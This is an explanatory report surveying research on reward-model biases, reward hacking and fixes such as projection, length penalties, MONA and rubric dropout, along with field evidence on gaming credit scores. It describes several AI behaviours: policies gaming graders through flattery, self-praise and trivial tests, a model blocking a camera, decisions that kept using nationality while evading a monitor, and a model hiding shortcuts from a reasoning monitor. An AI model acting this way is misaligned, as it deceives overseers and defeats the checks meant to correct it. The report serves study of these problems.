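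Deleting a direction can also destroy such information. Fein and colleagues attached a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and recorded which statement the reward model scored highest. A well-calibrated model should favour higher confidence on questions it gets right. The table shows the correlation between this preferred confidence level and correctness after the researchers removed different amounts of the directions for stated confidence.

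| Reward model | Nothing removed | Half removed | All removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

Full removal helped the worst-calibrated of these three models and harmed the other two. For AllenAI's model, shrinking the feature's influence instead of dropping it worked best, as it often does for a lender's linear score.

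Reward models also favour answers in certain positions, such as the last option in a list. Projection reduced this bias in one model but not in another. When the researchers moved the correct option among four positions in maths questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points for DeBERTa but stayed at about 7.6 for Skywork's Llama model.

### Sycophancy and style

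Fein and colleagues classify length, uncertainty and position as biases that a simple projection can reduce, and *sycophancy*, meaning excessive agreement with the user, as one that is hard to reduce this way. In their test, the user suggests an answer along with the question. Reward models preferred the user's wrong answer on 24 to 63 per cent of the questions they could otherwise get right, depending on the model.

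Projecting out a direction for agreement made Skywork's larger Qwen model less likely to follow bad suggestions. On BigBench, a varied set of reasoning tasks, the rate fell from 36.5 to 16 per cent. But when the model was wrong by itself and the user was right, it accepted the correction 17 per cent of the time, down from 57 per cent. On maths, the same change made AllenAI's model follow bad suggestions more often, up from 76 to 89 per cent, and good ones much less often, down from 96 to 28 per cent.

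Agreeing with a user who is right and agreeing with one who is wrong look similar inside the model. The researchers trained a linear classifier to tell the two apart from the model's internal numbers. Its *AUC*, the chance that it ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, was between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing. Deleting the direction for agreement therefore tends to make the reward model disregard users' views, whether they are right or wrong.

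Retraining the reward model may work better. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports that a penalty during training made a reward model less vulnerable to answers that were flattering but wrong. That experiment used training data contaminated with sycophantic signals, which may be easier to remove than those that arise naturally.

The other bias that Fein and colleagues class as resistant is a preference for the writing style of particular language models. They measured how much more probable each of 4,800 answers was under one language model than under nine others, and correlated this with the answer's reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in magnitude, but the smallest Skywork model's scores correlated at 0.37 with the style of Qwen2.5 7B.

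The evidence that projection fails to remove style bias is weaker than the evidence that it fails to remove sycophancy. The researchers argue that a single direction can't capture style because it depends on the prompt and is mixed with content, but they don't report how the scores change when they project that direction out. They do report how well a classifier could still detect each bias after they removed one direction. Its AUC fell to between 0.53 and 0.62 for style, and to between 0.51 and 0.77 for length, which they class as easy to remove.

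### Comparing length fixes

Designers have several other ways to reduce length bias. The simplest is to subtract a fixed amount per word or token from the score. ODIN, by Lichang Chen and colleagues, trains a reward model with two outputs, one meant to absorb length and the other quality, and keeps only the second. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, compare these with a method of their own, FiMi-RM:

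1. Train an ordinary reward model, including its length bias.
2. Train a small network to predict the reward model's score from an answer's length alone.
3. Train the reward model further to predict people's preferences while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the small network's predictions.
4. Alternate between the last two steps, so that the small network keeps up with the bias that remains.

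The small network showed that scores rose steeply with length up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off or fell slightly. A fixed penalty per token doesn't fit this shape. If a reward model adds one point for the first 100 tokens and nothing after that, a penalty of one point per 100 tokens corrects a 100-token answer exactly but leaves a 400-token answer 3 points too low.

The table gives results for reward models built on Qwen2.5 7B. The first two columns show how often each reward model agreed with people when people preferred the longer answer and when they preferred the shorter one. The researchers also used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train policies directly on pairs of answers labelled by each reward model. GPT-4 compared the trained policies' answers with the starting model's, and the win rates are statistically adjusted for length.

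| Reward model | Accuracy, longer preferred | Accuracy, shorter preferred | Policy's win rate | Policy's average length, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80.7% | 56.9% | 58.6% | 254 |
| Fixed penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 57.7% | 227 |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 58.9% | 244 |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 62.2% | 174 |

FiMi-RM had the most balanced accuracy and produced the best policy, although its overall accuracy was slightly lower than the plain model's (69.8 per cent against 70.1). Overall accuracy can make a biased model look good, because people preferred the longer answer in 58 per cent of the test pairs, and a reward model that used only length would get those pairs right. But Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people often have good reasons to prefer more detail, so the right correlation between length and reward may not be zero.

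Another method, by Zeyu Huang and colleagues, adjusts the scores from a finished reward model by estimating the typical score for answers of each length and subtracting it. To compare this calibration with projection, Fein and colleagues generated 64 answers to each prompt and used the reward model to select one. The table averages the results over their five reward models. The correlations, shown without their sign, are between length and score among answers to the same prompt.

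| | No fix | Calibration | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length correlation, general prompts | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Win rate against no fix, general prompts | – | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| Length correlation, maths | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Correct answers, maths | 62.1% | 61.2% | 62.8% |

Calibration looks much better on a different measure. Across the pooled answers to all the general prompts, calibration lowered the average correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. But a pooled correlation can be low even when longer answers to the same prompt score higher. Suppose an easy prompt has answers of 100 and 200 words that score 1.25 and 2.25, and a hard prompt has answers of 500 and 600 words that score 1 and 2. The correlation between length and score across all four answers is zero, yet the longer answer to each prompt scores one point higher. Selection and policy training both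 compare answers to the same prompt, so this bias can affect them even when the pooled correlation doesn't show it.

Projection helped only slightly in this test. Nearly all of the improvement in maths came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8 to 36.4 per cent, while the other four models barely changed. On general prompts, projection made the choices of AllenAI's model significantly worse, with a win rate of 46.2 per cent, even though its scores depended less on length. For these prompts, the researchers had taken the direction from the longest and shortest answers. Those answers may also differ in quality, so projection may have removed some useful information.

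### Shorter answers, more confidence

The comparisons so far measure length and overall quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) examines what else changes when a designer suppresses one bias. Lamparth, Fein and Mykel Kochenderfer also worked on the earlier paper, so this one isn't an independent check on it, though it does list projection among the fixes that failed in at least one setting.

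They trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, with the Skywork reward model based on Llama. The training algorithm was GRPO, which generates several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They changed the reward to

$$\text{reward model's score} - \lambda \times \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

and trained four policies, each with a different random seed, for each of three values of $\lambda$: 0, 4 and 8. The table compares the averages with no penalty and with the largest one.

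| | No penalty | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length, tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUC of confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

The AUC is the chance that the policy states more confidence in a random correct answer than in a random wrong one. TriviaQA consists of factual questions that the policy must answer in its own words. Accuracy on MMLU, which is multiple choice, stayed the same. The penalty made answers shorter, as intended, but the policies also became more confident while getting more TriviaQA questions wrong.

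The policies trained without a length penalty stayed at the starting model's levels of confidence and accuracy, so the penalty caused the changes. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution* because the optimization pressure moved from length to another feature. Hedging adds words, which the penalty discourages, and reward models tend to score it lower, so both push the policy to hedge less.

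The experiment doesn't show that overconfidence caused the wrong answers. A penalty on every token may also make a policy less likely to work through a question before answering, which would lower accuracy directly. The reward model may have mattered too, because it was one of the models that already scored verbose maths solutions too low. Its scores still rose slightly with length on general prompts, but the penalty may have had little bias to correct.

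A length penalty might also encourage flattery. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. In the training experiment, however, the length penalty had no statistically significant effect on sycophancy.

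### How removing one bias moves another

A simple model shows how substitution can happen without any change in how the reward model treats the second feature. With the usual KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies the starting policy's probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If the features are normally distributed under the starting policy with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and the score is a weighted sum with weights $c$, the average features shift by

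$$\frac{\Sigma c}{\beta}.$$

Lamparth and colleagues derive this formula, but the numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose the score gives length a weight of 1 and confidence a weight of 0.5, both features have a variance of 1, and $\beta$ is 1. The designer then removes length from the score completely.

| Correlation between length and confidence | Score counts | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
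|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | Both | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| −0.6 | Confidence only | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| +0.6 | Both | +1.3 | +1.1 |
| +0.6 | Confidence only | +0.3 | +0.5 |

In the first row, the shift in confidence is $-0.6 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.5 = -0.1$. Longer answers tend to be less confident, so rewarding length lowers confidence and hides the reward model's preference for confident answers. Without the reward for length, the shift rises by 0.6, to 0.5. If the correlation is positive, rewarding length raises confidence, and removing that reward cuts the shift by more than half. The same edit to the same reward model can therefore worsen or reduce the bias toward confidence, depending on how length and confidence are correlated in the starting policy's answers.

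Removing a feature can also change how strongly training pushes the policy. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so a larger spread of scores takes the policy further from its starting point. Removing a feature usually narrows the spread but can widen it. In an example from Lamparth and colleagues, the removed feature was negatively correlated with the others and partly cancelled them out, so removing it raised the variance of the scores from 1.25 to 2.

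### What a fixed test set cannot detect

Lamparth and colleagues classify a fix by comparing a policy trained on the original score with one trained on the corrected score. They check whether the true reward changed and whether any spurious feature other than the one the fix targeted changed.

| True reward | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
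| Stays the same | Silent non-op | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

By this scheme, the length penalty in their experiment is a harmful substitution, with accuracy on TriviaQA standing in for the true reward.

Designers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers, called an *audit set*. The paper proves that no measurement on an audit set can always distinguish successful mitigation from contaminated success, harmful substitution or overcorrection, even if the designer knows the true reward of every answer in it. The proof uses a score that adds two spurious features and real quality with equal weights. Real quality is the true reward, and the fix removes one of the spurious features.

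The cases differ only in the starting policy. They share the same audit set, original score and corrected score, so every measurement on the audit set is the same too. By the formula above, removing the first feature changes each of the others by $-1/\beta$ times its correlation with the first. The table uses $\beta = 1$.

| Removed feature's correlation with the other bias | Removed feature's correlation with quality | Change in other bias | Change in quality | Outcome |
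|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The classification counts any change in how much the policy exploits the other bias as substitution, even in the second and third rows, where the policy exploits it less than before. The theorem doesn't depend on this. If the first correlation is −0.5 in those rows, the other bias rises by 0.5 and everything else in the table stays the same.

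The theorem shows that an audit set can mislead, but doesn't show that this is common. It also applies only when the audit answers come from a source other than the starting policy. If they come from the starting policy, a designer who knows $\beta$ can weight each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ to estimate what the trained policy would do. This works poorly if the trained policy would often give answers that the starting policy almost never gives.

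Developers use the same benchmark to choose reward models for many different policies. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Hamish Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model that scored highest on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, produced the weakest policy.

The choice of audit set can also change the correction. If scores rise with length only up to 100 tokens, as they roughly did for Zhao and colleagues, the correction estimated from short answers would be large and the one estimated from long answers would be almost zero. Lamparth and colleagues simulated the opposite case, a score that rises faster as the targeted feature grows. Changing only that feature's average value in the audit set changed the outcome from contaminated success to harmful substitution.

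### A test after optimisation

A second theorem states that measuring the two optimised policies is enough to tell the outcomes apart. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since the classes depend only on how the true reward and the spurious features differ between the policies. In practice, the test has three steps:

1. Starting from the same policy, optimise against the original score and the corrected one, either with a short training run or by generating many answers and keeping the highest-scoring.
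2. Measure the true reward and every suspected spurious feature in both sets of results.
3. Treat differences within the range of sampling noise as zero, and look up the outcome in the table of classes.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend repeating this with at least two starting policies from different model families and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Tracking more features makes false alarms more likely. With ten independent features and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm on each, a fix that affects none of them would still appear to change at least one about 40 per cent of the time.

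Knowing what to measure is hard. The true reward is easy to check for maths or trivia but not for open-ended advice, and a policy may move towards a feature that nobody thought to track. If a fix passes, the designer can therefore rule out substitution only among the features they measured. Targeting more biases at once has the same limitation. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) addresses length, paragraph breaks, overlapping wording, exclamation marks and bold text together, but not confidence.

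Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published attempts to remove biases from reward models or from policies trained on preferences. None reported enough evidence to show that the mitigation worked. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these, calibration and projection, came from tests by Lamparth's team. Another twelve measured the optimised policy and found an improvement, but didn't report enough about other spurious features to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen didn't measure the effect on the policy's true reward. The review shows a lack of evidence rather than a high rate of failure, so many of these fixes may still work.

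### Safety prompts

A length penalty can also favour refusals, because they are often short. With $\lambda = 8$, a 20-token refusal gains 14.4 points relative to a 200-token answer. This may be desirable if the request is dangerous, but not if it only sounds dangerous. The penalty also discourages adding a warning to a helpful answer, because the warning makes the answer longer.

There is little direct evidence on the size of these effects. RewardBench 2 includes safety prompts, but Fein and colleagues report only overall accuracy on it, which fell from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent when they projected out length. They treated any loss smaller than 5 points as acceptable. The overall figure could hide a larger loss on safety prompts. If these made up a fifth of the benchmark, a 4-point fall on them alone would lower overall accuracy by 0.8 points. Zhao and colleagues trained their reward models on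 Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers, but tested the resulting policies on general conversation and instruction following, not on safety.

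## Experiments on removing or adding training signals

Adding a length penalty to an existing reward made a small language model overconfident. Designers also drop reward terms, change their weights, or stop some rewards from influencing some actions. The policy still receives the same inputs but learns from different feedback.

### Nine faulty rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt made an early systematic comparison of faulty rewards. They wrote nine such rewards for four simulations: road traffic with a few self-driving cars, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane flies along a river. They then trained policies on these rewards and scored the policies on what they took to be the true reward.

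Some of the faulty rewards have the right aims but the wrong weights. Others use the wrong concept, such as traffic speed instead of commuting time. One has the wrong scope, because it measures the right kind of thing in only part of the road network. The last column of the table shows whether the true reward fell as the researchers made the policy's neural network larger.

| Simulation | Fault in the reward | Type | Did the true reward fall? |
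|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Weights | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Weights | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed replaces commuting time | Concept | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near a merge | Scope | Yes, suddenly |
| COVID | Weight on health too small | Weights | No |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Concept | Yes, suddenly |
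| Riverraid | Weight on smooth movement too small | Weights | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Concept | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost | Concept | Yes, gradually |

Rewards with the wrong weights did harm in one of four cases, and rewards based on the wrong concepts did harm in three of four. Nine hand-made examples can't establish a general rate, but the pattern fits the theorems on incomplete proxies, in which the harm comes from attributes the reward omits.

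The traffic simulation shows how average speed, a plausible substitute reward, can fail. Suppose a self-driving car needs to merge onto a highway with 19 other cars. If it merges, all 20 cars travel at 28 metres per second. If it stops on the ramp, the other 19 travel at 30 and the average over all 20 is 28.5. Stopping therefore earns more reward, although the passengers in the stopped car never arrive. Small policies merged, slowing the other cars slightly, while larger ones stopped the car.

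In the COVID simulation, the policy tightens, loosens or keeps the restrictions each day. Larger policies tightened them before hospitals had filled up, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. The true reward penalizes this because restrictions without a visible outbreak are unpopular. In the insulin simulation, larger policies lowered the patient's health risk but gave more insulin. Pan and colleagues price a unit at $0.32 and an emergency hospital visit at $1,350, so extra insulin pays for itself only if it prevents at least one visit per about 4,200 units. Many patients would pay more than that for safety. Whether these two cases count as gaming depends heavily on whose goal is treated as the true one, unlike the case of the car stuck on a ramp, which nobody wants.

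Policies can also become more capable without a larger network. In the traffic simulation, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward but left the proxy reward about the same. More COVID testing, which gives the policy better information, had a similar but smaller effect. In Riverraid, the weak incentive for smooth movement did no harm as networks grew, but longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. A designer who tests a reduced reward on a small or briefly trained policy may therefore wrongly conclude that the missing term didn't matter.

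Checking the correlation between proxy and true reward wouldn't have helped much, because it was positive in most of the simulations the researchers examined, including some where the true reward fell. They also tried to detect bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a small, trusted policy, but every detector had an AUC below 60 per cent on at least one task.

### Cutting the time horizon

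Reinforcement learning normally trains each action on all the rewards that follow it, so a policy can learn to do something early on that makes a later reward easier to get. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove this link. Their method trains each action only on

$$r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $r^A$ is an overseer's approval. The overseer, a person or another model, judges how useful the action looks for the rest of the task, without seeing how things turn out. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

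In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.9, and the model's code then passes half of the thorough tests but all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the reward for the code, which brings the totals to 1.4 for thorough tests and 1.9 for trivial ones, so it favours trivial tests. MONA leaves out the reward for the code when it trains the test-writing step, so it favours neither.

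Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training led the model to write trivial tests, many with the same expected output. The resulting model earned a higher measured reward than the one trained with MONA but did worse on a separate set of good tests. Both methods used the same rewards, and the model tried the same kinds of hack under each. In the example, though, MONA's reward doesn't favour thorough tests either. The model probably wrote them out of existing habit, much as teachers on a fixed wage may willingly cover untested subjects. The researchers had also told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve, and this makes the result harder to generalise.

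The second experiment used invented loan applications. The model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then made the loan decision from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Cash flow indicated the right decision 70 per cent of the time, but the researchers had biased the data so that nationality always indicated it. Under ordinary training, the model almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than it could have using only the legitimate information. Its performance dropped sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, so its decisions still depended on nationality. The same change didn't affect the MONA model's performance, and that model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

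Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. The results were much the same, perhaps because the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. The monitor's signal therefore seems to have had little effect, whether it penalized or rewarded these mentions, whereas cutting the link between the final decision and the earlier rewriting step stopped the hack.

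The third experiment allowed longer plans. An agent on a small grid earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for every move. The game ends when a camera detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. If pushing in one box takes 10 moves, the agent earns 0.9. If blocking the camera and pushing in both takes 30, it earns 1.7. An agent that looked only one step ahead and relied on approval for guidance pushed in one box. Agents that optimised over enough future moves learned to block the camera.

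Short horizons can also make an agent worse at the task. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to get a box into the hole reliably. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons were long enough for the task but too short for the hack. A designer without access to the true reward would have trouble finding such a horizon.

The approval must not depend on what happens next. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model complete each application and used its result as the approval. The model being trained then learned to influence the copy's decision, and nationality mattered again. Even an honest forecast can cause this problem. If people bet on which summaries will lead to high rewards, some may notice that a summary reveals the nationality and predict success. The overseer would then approve the summary without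 knowing why.

MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as flattering a user within one answer or writing code that simply returns the outputs its tests expect. It also rules out good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo in its match against Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought losing such plans was too great a drawback for the systems of the time, and recommended MONA for more capable systems whose plans people can't reliably check.

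### When a policy finds a biased grader

Many tasks have no automatic check, so developers write a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good answer, and have a language model grade answers against it. The grader may favour things that aren't on the list. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted such biases deliberately, so that they could compare each policy's reward with the same reward minus the bias:

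$$\text{reward} = \text{rubric score} + \alpha b.$$

Here $b$ is 1 if an answer contains the favoured pattern and 0 if it doesn't, and $\alpha$ was 0.5 in the main experiments. The patterns were particular words, a particular format, phrases that bless the reader, and praise for the answer itself. The researchers trained Qwen3 4B, a small language model, with each bias on following instructions and on answering health questions.

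Hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations. The exceptions were the blessings in instruction following and the format in health, perhaps because the model so rarely produced them there. The researchers defined the start of hacking as the step when the bonus had clearly raised the average reward and the pattern had become common among high-scoring answers.

To explain the timing, the researchers calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. This is the odds that a good answer contains the pattern, divided by the odds that a poor one does. For example, if 20 per cent of good answers and 30 per cent of poor ones contained self-praise, the odds would be 0.25 and 0.43, and the ratio would be about 0.58.

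| Task | Favoured pattern | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |

Within each task, hacking began earlier when the pattern was more common in good answers. When a pattern is common in good answers, training that rewards those answers also reinforces the pattern, even without the bonus. There were only six runs, and the order doesn't hold perfectly across the two tasks, but the differences in timing are large. A developer who stopped checking after 300 steps would have missed self-praise entirely.

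How fast a hack spread after that seems to depend on how easily the model could produce the pattern. When the researchers asked the model for each pattern, it produced the words every time, the blessings 99 per cent of the time and self-praise 95 per cent, but the format only 66 per cent. The format was also the only pattern that didn't spread rapidly within 100 steps of the start of hacking. Its share took about 140 steps to grow from 20 to 30 per cent.

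It took about that long whether $\alpha$ was 0.3, 0.5 or 1. This is surprising, because shrinking the weight on an easily faked feature in a lender's linear score reduces gaming. The explanation may be the training algorithm, GRPO, which divides the differences between answers to a prompt by their spread. If the answers differ only in the bonus, a bonus of 0.3 therefore has exactly the same effect as a bonus of 1. So shrinking a biased term may do much less than removing it once the answers are otherwise equally good.

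Removing the bonus for self-praise raised the model's scores. On a test of instruction following, the model scored 31.7 per cent before training, 33.3 after training without a planted bias, and 23.7 after training with the bonus. On health questions, the figures were 42.8, 47.4 and 36.1. Of the planted biases, self-praise took the longest to appear but lowered scores the most on both tests.

### Leaving out criteria at random

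Real rubrics don't have a known bias to remove, and most of their criteria serve a purpose. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) leave out a different random selection of criteria at every training step. They score all the answers to a prompt in that step with the same reduced rubric, so the answers remain comparable.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models on medical and scientific questions, using a cheap language model as the grader. Every 20 steps, a stronger "gold" grader also scored the trained model's answers to other questions. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's gold score on medical questions peaked at around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap grader's score kept rising, to 72 per cent. On science questions, the model eventually filled its answers with repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every late answer ran to the length limit. The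 table gives this model's gold scores, where "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria left out | Medical, peak | Medical, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout barely changed the best score but slowed the decline afterwards, and the advantage lasted when the researchers trained for longer. It didn't prevent over-optimisation, since the science score still fell by more than 10 points. Smaller models usually benefited too, although leaving out half the criteria gave the smallest model no gain on medical questions. Each setting had only one run, so some of the smaller differences may be chance.

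The improvement came mostly from criteria that are hard to satisfy with a template. At the end of training, the model trained with half the rubric left out met 44 per cent of the context-awareness criteria on medical questions, compared with 31 per cent for the model trained with the full rubric. Both models met about 36 per cent of the communication criteria.

Dropout makes the reward noisier for answers that rely on one criterion, without changing which answers score best on average. Suppose one answer beats its rivals by 4 points on a single criterion and another beats them by 1 point on each of four. If each criterion has an even chance of being in the rubric, both answers lead by 2 points on average. The standard deviation is 2 points for the first answer, which leads by either 4 points or none, and 1 point for the second. Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the learning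 of narrow tricks more than that of broad improvements, though they haven't shown that it explains their results.

They also varied how much of the rubric to leave out. On medical questions, leaving out 20 to 50 per cent did at least as well late in training as using the full rubric. At 60 per cent, the gold score was half a point lower, perhaps because too few criteria remained to cover what makes an answer good. Keeping every criterion but giving more weight to those that best separate the answers did worse, at 27.0 per cent. The extra weight may have gone to the criteria that the policy was learning to exploit.

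Dropout is less effective when a rubric contains near-duplicate criteria. If three criteria all reward a clear structure and each has an independent 50 per cent chance of being left out, all three are left out together only one time in eight, and the policy is still rewarded for structure the rest of the time. Grouping similar criteria and leaving out whole groups raises the chance of removing all three to one in two. This version improved the gold score further for every model size and both subjects. Although redundancy helps a spam filter, it hurts a rubric because the policy can collect several rewards for one trick.

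None of these experiments tested removing criteria permanently. With dropout, a policy that neglects a criterion still loses points whenever that criterion is included again, so the result doesn't support switching to a permanently shorter rubric.

### Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning

Developers can also add a signal to try to prevent hacks. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so developers can check it for signs of a planned shortcut. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning as well.

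*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage reporting that language about such shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning over the run. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 per cent, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the 26 per cent rise reflects the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

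In a similar run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is probably why the model stopped mentioning them in the other run. The comparison doesn't show that the penalty caused the rise in shortcuts, which can become more common during training anyway.

Google's policy, which thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, is not to train directly against its monitors or use their output as a training signal, so that the model's reasoning stays useful as evidence.

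### Which terms to cut

One way to judge whether to remove part of a reward is to check whether a hack would gain or lose points from it. Trivial tests made the later reward for code easier to earn, and self-praise earned a bonus, so separating the tests from the later reward and deleting the bonus removed incentives to game. The full reward would have penalized excessive lane changes and unpopular restrictions, so weakening or omitting those penalties removed constraints on gaming.

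A rubric criterion such as "well organised" rewards an empty template but also penalises a muddled answer, which is a reason to apply it intermittently instead of deleting it. A penalty on written reasoning applies to what the model says about a shortcut, not to taking it. Leaving this penalty out of training therefore removes little protection, and developers can still read the reasoning.

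## Field evidence from credit and poverty scores

Researchers can pay people to change the data a scoring system uses about them, and so measure how much the change costs them. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) describes such an experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya.

The experiment imitated digital credit, in which an app scores applicants on how they use their phones and offers small loans to those who score well. About 27 per cent of Kenyan adults had such a loan at the time, and some borrowers had learned to game the scores. Bloomberg reported in 2015 that a fraudster used 30 SIM cards over several months to work out a lender's approval patterns, then took $30,000 in one day.

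Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they offered payments instead. Their app recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use, including calls, texts and battery levels. Each week the app could offer a reward that depended on some of these measures.

### Measuring the cost of faking

Each week during the first stage, some participants received a flat payment, which let the researchers see how they normally used their phones. Others received a randomly chosen offer for one behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. A few offers deducted money for each action instead. Because the offers were random, people offered a high rate for calls were otherwise similar to people offered a low one, so any systematic difference in their calling came from the rate.

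The researchers assume the same quadratic costs as Kaur and colleagues, so a payment of $\beta$ per unit should change a behaviour by $\beta/c$, and they can calculate the cost $c$ from the response. For example, if paying one cent per text leads people to send 25 more texts a week, $c$ is 1/25, or 0.04. The last column of the table applies the same formula to the researchers' estimates.

| Behaviour | Estimated cost $c$ | Extra units a week at one cent each |
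|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who text the participant | 6.04 | 0.2 |
| Day-to-day standard deviation of evening texts | 92 | 0.01 |

Incoming calls are harder to manipulate than outgoing ones because someone else has to make them. For texts the difference is tiny, perhaps because friends usually reply. Measures of variability tend to be harder to manipulate than simple counts or averages, although a one-unit change in standard deviation isn't directly comparable to one more text.

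The estimates are rough. The number of texts rose by an estimated 24.5 for each cent paid per text, with a standard error of 16.1. The estimation method also pushes costs towards infinity unless the data show a response, so some of the largest costs, which run into the millions, may mean only that the researchers detected no change.

People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour. Those who described their technical skills as advanced found it 9 per cent easier on average, and someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. Correcting the constant can't remove these differences. They were largest for the behaviours that were easiest to change, so those behaviours added the most noise to a score.

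### Lowering weights instead of dropping features

An ordinary regression chooses weights that fit people's normal behaviour $x$. The researchers instead fit the behaviour they expect once the rule is in use:

$$\min_{\alpha,\beta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(y - \alpha - \beta^\top (x + C^{-1}\beta)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $y$ is the payment the designer would make if they knew the person's true characteristic, $\alpha$ is a constant, and $C$ contains that person's costs of manipulating the features. Since the designer doesn't know how good an applicant is at gaming, the method averages over random draws from the estimated distribution of gaming ability. It tends to reduce the weights most on the features that are easiest to manipulate, as Frankel and Kartik recommend.

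Björkegren and colleagues call the usual practice of excluding suspect features a "dogmatic prior". A designer who drops some features and fits the others as usual acts as if the dropped ones cost nothing to fake and the others could not be faked. Most of the costs in the table fall between these extremes.

The next table shows two rules for paying people according to their income. The standard rule comes from the lasso, and the robust rule comes from the new method. The weights are in shillings per action.

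| Behaviour | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Calls made | +0.625 | +0.542 |
| Texts sent | −0.395 | −0.107 |
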